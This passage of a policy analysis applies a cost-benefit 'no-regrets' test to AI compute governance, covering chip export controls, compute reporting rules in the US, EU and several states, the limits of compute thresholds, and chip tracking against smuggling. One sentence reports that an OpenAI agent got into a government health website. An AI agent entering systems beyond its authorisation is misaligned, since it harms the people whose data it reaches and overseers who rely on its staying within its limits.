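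The comparison fails most clearly over how others react. People may respond to a new sea wall by building behind it, but the wall doesn't change how the sea behaves. A rival state that can't buy chips may design its own, obtain foreign ones through intermediaries, invest in algorithms that need fewer, or restrict something the other side needs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that restricting chip sales to another country brings ordinary security benefits worth $8 billion a year and costs exporters $5 billion. The restriction passes the test by $3 billion. If the other country retaliates in a way that costs $4 billion, the restriction fails by $1 billion. If that country then learns to make good chips itself, the security benefits shrink each year, and exporters may never win back some of the customers they lost.

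Several critics think such reactions defeat the purpose. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026) that the United States cannot use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading. Kapoor and Narayanan are milder in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They call chip controls "a modest intervention" of a kind countries routinely make, but think them a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, because publicly available models trail the leaders by a few months at most. They warn that a government determined to contain those capabilities would have to go on to license models and restrict what researchers may publish. They assert the length of the lag rather than measure it, and a few months could be valuable to people defending hospitals or power grids.

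Reactions to a policy can also change which scenario comes about. In CFG's "Arms Race" future, export controls tighten and governments put competition ahead of safety. If a control makes that future more likely, it raises the chance of the danger it was supposed to reduce. Checking the control against each scenario separately won't reveal this, because the no-regrets test treats the scenarios as fixed before the government acts.

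Defenders of the comparison can reply that some measures provoke hardly any reaction. A foreign government loses nothing when an American company reports a training run to an American office. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. When the government asked for comments, none of the AI companies the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea, although some wanted changes and stressed that officials must keep the information secure.

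This is a good reply for reporting requirements. Small burdens can still change behaviour. For example, a developer might keep its training runs just below the reporting threshold. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* also lists "regulatory arbitrage", in which companies move to wherever the rules are weakest, among the reasons to set some rules internationally. But a company is unlikely to move abroad to avoid emailing a report. Reactions will tend to be stronger when a measure takes more away from others, so the climate comparison is much safer for a domestic reporting requirement than for a ban on sales. Reactions can also be helpful, if other countries copy a rule that works and companies then have only one form to fill in.

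### Compared with what, and for whom

Even with the reactions settled, an advocate and an opponent of a restriction can both calculate correctly and reach different verdicts because they use different baselines. Ignoring retaliation, the earlier restriction, which brings $8 billion in benefits and costs $5 billion, passes if the advocate compares it with free trade. But if a milder licensing rule is already in force, bringing $7 billion in benefits and costing $2 billion, the opponent can compare the restriction with that rule instead. Switching to the restriction would add $1 billion in benefits and $3 billion in costs, so it would fail by $2 billion.

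The choice of whose welfare counts can also reverse the verdict. The $5 billion covers only the exporters' loss, but foreign buyers also lose whatever they would have gained from the chips beyond the price they would have paid. If that comes to $6 billion, the restriction produces a net gain of $3 billion a year for the country that imposes it and a net loss of $3 billion a year for the world. The world may lose more than that, because a rival will count some of that country's added security as a loss.

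The Carnegie Endowment (2025) distinguishes three possible goals for American policy on chip exports: control, promotion of American technology, and leverage over other countries. It says that pursuing control as far as possible could mean much tighter restrictions on US allies too. A calculation that counted only American costs and benefits would leave out those allies' losses. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* takes a wider view in its subtitle, "No Winners, Many Losers", and describes the October 2022 controls as unilateral and extraterritorial, meaning that they also bound companies outside the United States.

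Counting people in every country sometimes makes a measure look better. Suppose uncontrolled AI could kill people everywhere. If a country with a twentieth of the world's population counted only its own citizens, its estimate would include only a twentieth of the lives a good safety measure might save. It might then reject a measure that would be worth paying for if everyone were counted. In this respect compute rules are more like emissions cuts than local flood warnings, so an assessment of any compute rule should give the result both for the country that adopts it and for the world.

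## Compute reporting

A reporting duty lets a developer train any model it likes, as long as it tells a public authority. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a detailed scheme of this kind and estimated how much work it would involve. The next administration revoked the underlying order before the scheme became binding, but the scheme is still the best guide to what companies would have to do under a reporting duty.

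### How the American scheme would have worked

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information about AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In January 2024 the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning such models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety results, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and other tech giants will have warn US government*.

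The 2024 proposal would have replaced this one-off survey with a routine. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) gives two triggers. One is a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The other is a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second and very fast links between its machines. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a cluster of roughly 100,000 of them would count. A company that met either condition would then go through these steps:

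1. It emails the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that also administers export controls, every quarter. The email lists large training runs and clusters from that quarter and any planned for the next six months.
2. BIS sends back questions, which the company must answer within 30 days. They cover the training itself, who holds the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), how the company protects them from theft, and the results of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous.
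3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. It has seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new to report says so every quarter, and may stop after seven such quarters in a row.

BIS would have used the answers to judge whether the defence industry could rely on the models and whether the government should pay for safeguards. The proposal gave BIS no power to stop a training run.

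The timetable allowed a company to finish a large run before it had to tell BIS. At the speed of Meta's Llama 3 cluster, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 175 days, so BIS would have heard about it well before the end. But a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at the same speed per chip would take only 29 days. A company that decided on 16 April to start such a run in May could have finished it before the next email was due on 15 July.

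### The laws in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold and a shorter deadline. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The notice must include the estimated compute and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer planning a run the size of Llama 3's would therefore have to give notice within two weeks of the plan becoming firm.

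The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported to it, and it must publish a list of the models it has classified. Classification brings much heavier duties than the notice. PPC Land (2025) reproduces Commission guidelines under which developers of classified models must evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

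California and New York instead use a compute threshold to decide which developers their laws cover. Under California's SB 53, training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP makes a company a "frontier developer". National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the resulting duties, which concern safety plans, risk assessments, incidents and whistleblowers. None requires a developer to give notice that a training run has begun. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and requires the largest developers to register with the state. Illinois's SB 315 also defines the models it covers by compute, and adds a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

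| Rule | Compute trigger | Notice about training or clusters | Wider duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and proposed rule | 10²⁶ FLOP, or a large cluster | Quarterly, looking six months ahead | Answers about security and test results | Order revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports | In force; enforcement began in August 2026 |
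| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Safety plans, risk summaries, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Registration of large developers | Safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A threshold set in the act | None | As in New York, plus audits | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; main duties from 2028 |

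Only the EU now has a duty to report training compute itself. In the United States, the federal approach is mostly voluntary. Several bills with mandatory duties have yet to become law, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary from November 2026. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. A later version would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

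It matters which of these duties an advocate is defending. If a state law prevents an accident because an auditor found a fault, the benefit comes from the audit, so the cost of the audit should be counted too. The rest of this test covers only the narrower duty to report large training runs and clusters and to answer follow-up questions.

### What reporting costs

BIS estimated that its rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each. BIS gave no hourly cost. At an assumed $200 an hour for engineers, lawyers and security staff, the companies' share is

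5,000 hours × $200 = $1 million a year

The authority also needs staff to read the reports. Ten officials, at an assumed $250,000 each including secure offices and computers, would cost another $2.5 million a year, bringing C to about $3.5 million.

The occasional email that Winter and Bullock describe is only the first step, and the answers take much longer to prepare. If the 5,000 hours were split evenly among just the five companies they counted, each would need about half of one employee's working year.

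The official figure could easily be too low. It came from the agency that wanted the rule, and nobody has compared it with time sheets. BIS also wrote in 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", but Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is five times the threshold, so more companies would have to report now. Even if the hours tripled and each cost $400, the total would be only $8.5 million. Small developers would pay almost nothing, because a company that can't afford a training run above the threshold has nothing to report.

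### Benefits if alignment is easy

To be no-regrets, reporting must have co-benefits worth about $3.5 million a year. That is a small amount for a national government, but the reports will only produce those co-benefits if somebody uses them.

Better industrial statistics are the most obvious possible benefit. BIS said it needed to know how many American companies were building large models to judge whether to support the industry. Yet more than seven months after the mandatory survey, the most specific figure it would give publicly was "between zero and 15", possibly to protect confidential answers. For its claim about the size of existing models, BIS cited a public article by Epoch AI rather than its own survey. If free research already answers the question, only what the reports add to it should count as a benefit.

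Reports on clusters would probably be of almost no help to electricity planners. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw more than 125 megawatts. A grid company has to know about a load of that size before it can connect the building, long before a quarterly email would arrive. The Commerce proposal does not list electricity planning among its uses.

The claim that reporting helps protect against theft has somewhat better support. Having its weights stolen would hurt a company badly even if the model were perfectly safe, and a government that knows which companies hold valuable weights can warn them about spies. The Bureau of Industry and Security went further and called the information "vital for ensuring" that models can withstand cyberattacks, but reporting security measures doesn't by itself improve them.

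The clearest case of an authority acting on this kind of information is in Europe. In late August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, some of which asked how they protect their models from attack, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office therefore chose whom to question partly by using a classification that starts from compute. It is unknown whether the answers have made any model harder to steal.

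A government might also learn from the reports that it can do without some rules. If tests of large models repeatedly found no danger, officials could drop a planned restriction. The EU procedure allows something similar on a small scale, since a developer can argue that its model is not risky. With invented figures, a 1 per cent chance each year of sparing companies an unnecessary rule that costs $500 million is worth $5 million, more than the whole cost of reporting. So far, though, legislatures have added duties rather than removed them.

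None of these benefits has an estimate that a sceptic would have to accept. An advocate can fairly say that exceeding a few million dollars is a low bar, but the Michigan insulation programme shows why someone should check that the benefits do so.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Governments would rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. They can estimate how much compute the training will use beforehand. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds for this reason, and adds that only a few companies can carry out the largest runs, each once or twice a year.

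Sara Hooker argued against fixed compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), because the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for them to work well. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended using thresholds to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide which precautions those models need.

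The relationship has since loosened because developers increasingly improve results by using more compute after training. A model can work longer on a question, or attempt it many times and keep the best answer. Training thresholds don't count the compute this uses, which is called inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that such thresholds miss "an entire class of high-capability deployments", though it still considers them useful for a first screening.

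*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a measure that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would get the same score if it used ten times as much compute to answer. The measure is difficult to apply because a developer knows its training compute when training ends, but its customers may decide later how long the model works on each question.

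*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts the state's governor convened, lists other weaknesses. Models for text, images and other material need very different amounts of compute, and a compute figure doesn't show how many people will use a model or for what. The report concludes, much as Heim and Koessler do, that training compute may work best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply.

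This reply works better for reporting than for stricter rules. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses a few hundred hours to reporting, whereas under a licensing law with the same filter it might lose a product. The filter's misses are more serious than its false alarms, because an authority can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists.

The reported number may also be wrong. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that companies don't necessarily track the exact compute they use. They could also count operations differently. The Commerce proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a company that counted the pair as one could report 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run that used 1.2 × 10²⁶ and exceeded the threshold. Ansari adds that developers might avoid thresholds by splitting a run between sites or by distillation, which means training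 a small model on a larger one's output. Developers determined to hide something are the most likely to do this.

### Thresholds that date

As algorithms improve, a growing number of capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold each year. Meanwhile, as the leading companies' training runs grow, more unremarkable models exceed it. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the capable models, but also even more of the unremarkable ones.

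Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect regulators to struggle to keep such criteria up to date. They propose regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than particular models, as governments already do with banks and insurers. A company's size changes more slowly than the compute behind its latest product, and an authority could ask the company about everything it is building. This approach could miss a small company with a dangerous model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers generic developer-level thresholds undesirable for now.

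California's legislators combined the two. The compute threshold determines who counts as a frontier developer, and the heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2027, a state department must also review the definitions every year, according to Mondaq's *California Governor Signs Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. This review addresses most of the complaint that the threshold will become obsolete, though it won't make compute a better measure of danger.

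### Unread reports and leaked ones

Reports are useful only if someone reads them. Early in 2026, California's Office of Emergency Services had only contact details on its website and had not released its official system for receiving reports, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The EU and New York have prepared better. The EU has appointed a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). New York has set up a university centre, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will help review companies' safety plans (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*).

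Even a well-staffed office may lack the information it needs. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. An incident report would have been more useful to him than a figure for training compute.

The answers BIS wanted could have helped thieves as well as officials, because together they would have described how each leading American developer protects its weights and which dangerous tasks its models can do. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The law would have kept the answers confidential unless the President decided that withholding them was contrary to the national defence.

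The risk depends mostly on how much the authority asks for. A leaked notice giving the developer's name, the size of the run and the planned dates might embarrass the company or help a competitor a little. A leaked account of the company's defences could help someone steal the model. Officials could inspect the most sensitive documents at the company without taking copies, though this would take more staff time.

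### From reporting to licensing

Some opponents object less to reporting itself than to what might follow. Once an authority has a threshold and a list of companies, it could start requiring permission for the runs that companies already report.

Several proposals attach stronger powers to the same kind of threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify compute thresholds. Two would license or monitor training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit them above 10²⁷. Of the other two, one would prohibit runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and the other above 10²⁴, so Llama 3 would have been illegal under either. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes compute thresholds that can trigger a pause in development, and cites their existing use in EU and US rules as an advantage.

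Supporters of the Commerce rule also wanted more from the start. Commenting on the proposal in *BIS rule for establishment of reporting requirements*, the Future of Life Institute asked that developers disclose unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it. A draft bill in Congress in June 2026 went much further, with audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

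But the American reporting duty didn't grow into licensing. It lasted about fifteen months before a new president revoked it. BIS would also have needed new legal authority to forbid a training run, and opponents could have fought any proposal to grant it.

Demands for stricter rules can also arise without any compute reporting. In November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate binding safety duties for frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government made the announcement on the day it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. The announcement contains no compute threshold, and the incident did more to bring about the plans than any list of training runs.

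The risk of licensing should count against reporting only to the extent that reporting increases it. Even a small increase could matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that licensing would be unnecessary and would cost $1 billion a year. If reporting made licensing 1 percentage point more likely, the expected cost would be $10 million a year, nearly three times the cost of the reports. A law that limited officials to collecting information, and expired unless legislators renewed it, would reduce that risk. It seems fair to treat licensing as a separate measure that must pass its own test, but an advocate who privately sees reporting as a first step towards licensing should include the cost of licensing.

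### Four scenarios and the abuse check

The results differ mainly according to whether dangerous systems would appear in the reports at all.

| | Large compute stays necessary | Large compute stops being necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | Breaks even if officials get $3.5 million of routine use from the reports each year | Probably a small loss, since the reports describe less of the industry |
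| Alignment is hard | Shows officials which developers to question, often before training ends | Misses many dangerous systems, and could mislead officials who trust the list |

Reporting could backfire by encouraging misplaced trust. When California's governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, he warned that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security". A reporting law would deserve the same criticism if ministers took a complete set of forms to mean that nobody was building anything dangerous.

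The Defense Production Act, the law behind the Commerce proposal, already allowed the American government to demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The main risk of abuse came from the proposal's open-ended question about any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", which an official could use to burden a company that had fallen out of favour. A short, fixed list of questions would remove most of that risk. The risk would be greater in a country with weak courts, where companies could not easily challenge a demand.

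On present evidence, compute reporting is very cheap insurance, at about $35 million over ten years. Suppose it gave a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting the $1 trillion loss in the earlier example, because officials learned of a dangerous project in time to act. G would then be $1 billion. Even with no co-benefits, reporting would be worth its cost if the probability that alignment is hard and large compute is still necessary were above the break-even level of 3.5 per cent. A 1 in 2,000 chance that leaked reports caused a loss of the same size would halve G and raise the break-even probability to 7 per cent, which is a good reason to ask for less information.

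How compute reporting fares on the no-regrets test depends on whether the authority uses the reports. If nobody uses them, they can't avert anything, and reporting is a small but plain loss. If officials use them only when they suspect a dangerous project, reporting is insurance. A short notice containing little worth stealing could be no-regrets if officials also got a few million dollars' worth of ordinary help from it each year. An authority could cheaply find out how much it uses the reports by recording every decision in which one made a difference, then publish the total after two or three years.

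## Chip tracking

Developers know how much compute they use, so an authority can ask them, but the seller of a chip often knows much less about where it ended up. Nvidia sells some chips directly, while others pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through large distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that American law holds Nvidia and the server builders responsible for a reseller's conduct only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. These companies must ask questions when they see warning signs, but nobody has to follow each chip through every later sale.

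A registry, location verification by the chip, or reports of diversion could fill this gap. Chipmakers would have a duty to report suspected diversion, and whistleblowers could earn a reward for reporting it. Location verification is the most intrusive of the three because the chip would have to answer signals while in use in the customer's building.

### Evidence of smuggling

American officials believe that Chinese companies have obtained billions of dollars' worth of restricted hardware, mainly through smuggling networks in South-East Asia, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report. US Senator Mike Rounds's office cited reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals worth more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

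Neither figure is a proper estimate of the total. Eight networks at $100 million each add up to at least $800 million, but that covers only the networks that were found, and "billions" could mean $2 billion or $50 billion. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $800 million would buy about 27,000 chips and $10 billion about 330,000, or roughly 0.1 and 1.7 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in May 2026. Even 27,000 chips would make a bigger cluster than the one Meta used to train Llama 3.

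The US Justice Department has brought several cases. In November 2025 it announced charges over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia, and in March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China (Asianet Newsable carried a congressional committee's summary of both). According to Avellar and Grunewald, the March case is against three men linked to Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during the visit.

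In the best-known suspected case, Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, is alleged to have helped supply restricted chips to China. Megaspeed denies this. Nvidia's general counsel put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a special licence to receive American goods. The listing is an administrative decision and doesn't prove that any chip went to China.

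Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he had not believed Megaspeed diverted chips, but that recent press reports raised new questions (TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*). He had earlier said that Nvidia examined all of Megaspeed's sites and "counted each one" of the units. A trustworthy location record for every chip could have confirmed or refuted his account much faster than months of investigation.

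It would not have addressed every concern, however. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A chip rented this way never leaves its approved building, so a location check would not detect a problem. Only a rule about customers, such as the one the Commerce Department issued in November 2026, can address that.

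### Registries and rewards

A chip registry would work much like a land registry. The maker would enter each chip's serial number, and each owner would record any sale or move. Ansari thinks engineers could build one soon without new research. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips as of 2023, so officials could register each chip at the factory. Later sales and moves would be harder to track, because a registry contains only what owners choose to enter. Checks on export documents have a similar weakness. Avellar and Grunewald rate their effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge papers and hide behind shell companies.

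They suggest testing registry entries with random return requests. An official picks serial numbers, and the owner has a day or two to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner whose chips are already in another country will struggle to meet the deadline. If a company has secretly moved a tenth of its chips and officials ask for 30 at random, the chance that they pick none of the moved chips is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If it has moved only one in a hundred, the chance is 74 per cent, so the method is much better at catching large diversions than small ones.

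The burden on owners looks modest, since operators at one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 GPUs already replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year because of faults. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that never appear in a registry. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House of Representatives, would pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. Someone whose tip led to a $100 million fine could receive at least $10 million, which might tempt a bookkeeper or a warehouse manager in a smuggling network. According to Mangalorean, the bill would also give BIS 120 days to set up a secure website for reports, require a formal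 investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and bar employers from dismissing or harassing staff who make lawful reports.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblower programmes to work well because such programmes have strong precedents and can be used to check many kinds of claim. Paying whistleblowers only for successful cases also gives them little reason to send in guesses. But an honest company that comes under suspicion would still have to pay its lawyers.

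### How a chip can show where it is

Advanced AI chips already contain a secret key, a number that lets a chip sign messages in a way that identifies it. Location verification uses the key in four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it straight back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and notes how long the reply took.
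4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, and they have to go there and back, so

maximum distance = delay × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. The chip may be much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. If the reply is slow, the timing from this server can't show whether the chip has moved.

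Whether 1,000 km is precise enough depends on how far the server is from China. Mainland China is more than 1,000 km from Singapore, so a chip's 10-millisecond reply to a server there would be evidence that the chip is not in mainland China. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 2 milliseconds to provide similar evidence. Using several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must lie where the circles around them overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a statistical version, which uses past delays around each server to estimate the chip's most likely location.

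Avellar and Grunewald count this among the methods governments could introduce in about a year, and report that engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. Ansari agrees that the software version is close to ready, but says that strongly tamper-resistant hardware still needs research. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for a rival system based on mobile-phone networks, calls delay-based checks the state of the art.

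A chip can reply only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so the method reveals nothing while the chip is in a lorry or a warehouse. A registry would help, since officials would know which chips should have started replying by now. A determined holder may also be able to defeat the check. Avellar and Grunewald think the check is still useful if it makes evasion more expensive, and they would use it to decide where to send inspectors.

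Location checks have costs but no benefits if nobody follows up on the alarms, and following up requires inspectors. BIS has a small budget and old technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would be enough.

### The position in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. By 4 December, the last senator whose approval it needed had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not by that date.

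The act may require less of chips than its supporters suggest. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site would qualify, so the department could comply without requiring any chip to report its location. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" visits need not be surprise visits, and that a company with notice could move the evidence. Her worry is reasonable after the Super Micro charges. The Standard reports that the act would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspect diversion.

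Nvidia has begun requiring some cloud companies to use chip-tracking software before the law does. The software, Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, helps data-centre operators manage their chips and can record where each one is. It was optional until early November 2026, when Nvidia made it a condition for South-East Asian cloud companies that want to be official partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install it, so that BIS could verify the chips' identity and location in its inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also make physical checks, but has disclosed no penalty for refusing.

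The software now covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which makes it hard to maintain an earlier claim, from an industry group that includes Nvidia, that tracking is untested and possibly infeasible. Even if each GPU is worth two H100s, they make up only about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The early users were also volunteers, so their experience can't show how well the software works against deliberate deception.

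### What tracking costs

Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of location verification at under $1 million for new firmware (the built-in software that runs a chip), plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers. Ansari puts it at less than $1 million in total over several years. Both took their figures from the same 2024 study by Brass and Aarne, so the difference between them suggests that even the simplest part of the cost is uncertain. Neither figure includes the work customers and officials would have to do.

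The table includes a rough allowance for that work. The server cost is the top of Avellar and Grunewald's range, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Form | Main costs | Total a year (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | 40 officials at $250,000 each; $5 to register each of 2 million chips | $20 million |
| Diversion reports | 100 investigations at $100,000 each, including companies' legal fees; $2 million for the website | $12 million |
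| Location verification | $12.5 million for servers; $20,000 at each of 1,000 data centres; $10 million to follow up alarms | $43 million |

The whistleblowers' rewards aren't counted as a cost because they are paid out of fines, so they transfer money between parties and use up very little of it. For the same reason, covering a programme's budget from fines doesn't show that the programme benefits society.

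Lost trust could cost more than anything in the table. In August 2025, Nvidia argued publicly against built-in controls, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily (2025)). A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden means of access to it. Nvidia said that either would give hackers a way in. China's internet regulator had just summoned the company over claims that the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, contained backdoors, which Nvidia denied.

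Nvidia's argument is strong against secret features and remote shut-off, but weaker against a location check that only signs a reply and whose code anyone can inspect. Infobae adds that Fleet Intelligence did not by default share a chip's location with Nvidia or the US government, at least before the 30 November announcement. But the Chinese episode shows that a chip can arouse suspicion without a proven backdoor, and a tracking requirement makes such suspicion more plausible. New code on millions of chips could also contain an accidental flaw. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a flaw that does $10 billion of damage would add $10 million a year to the expected cost.

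In the Townhall opinion article *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former US congressman warns of what happened after he voted in 1998 for a law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. Those rules were far more burdensome than a location check, so the precedent is stronger evidence against export controls than against tracking. Still, even a slight reaction to tracking would be expensive. If foreign customers spend $100 billion a year on American chips and take a thousandth of that elsewhere, exporters lose $100 million in sales and perhaps $50 million in profit. That would raise the US cost of location verification to $93 million a year. The world as a whole would lose less, because a foreign rival would gain some of the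 profit.

Some designs would make the reaction much stronger. *5G CATS* criticises existing schemes for only reporting a chip's location and leaving enforcement to others. It proposes hardware that can act against a chip that is in the wrong place. Ansari says the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many countries would refuse to let a foreign government hold that power over their data centres.

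### When better enforcement is a benefit

Supporters usually count the smuggling that tracking would prevent as a plain gain. It is a gain only if the export controls are themselves worth having. Let V be the yearly value to society of everyone obeying the controls instead of ignoring them, and let s be the share of violations that tracking prevents. The benefit of better enforcement is then roughly

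s × V

If V is $2 billion and tracking prevents a tenth of violations, society gains $200 million a year, which is more than any of the three forms costs. If the controls do more harm than good and V is minus $2 billion, equally successful tracking makes society $200 million a year worse off, so someone who thinks the controls are mistaken should regret effective enforcement.

Enforcement has some value whatever the rule is, because without it honest exporters lose business to dishonest ones. But dishonest firms gain much of what honest firms lose, so preventing that loss adds less to the total benefit than it seems to.

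A better reply is that tracking could replace harsher restrictions. A government that can check where chips are might allow sales it would otherwise forbid, and the extra trade would be a co-benefit even if AI proved easy to align. In December 2026, however, Congress was not offering that exchange. The same defence bill was due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. An advocate can claim this benefit once a government relaxes a restriction because of tracking.

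### Uses without export controls

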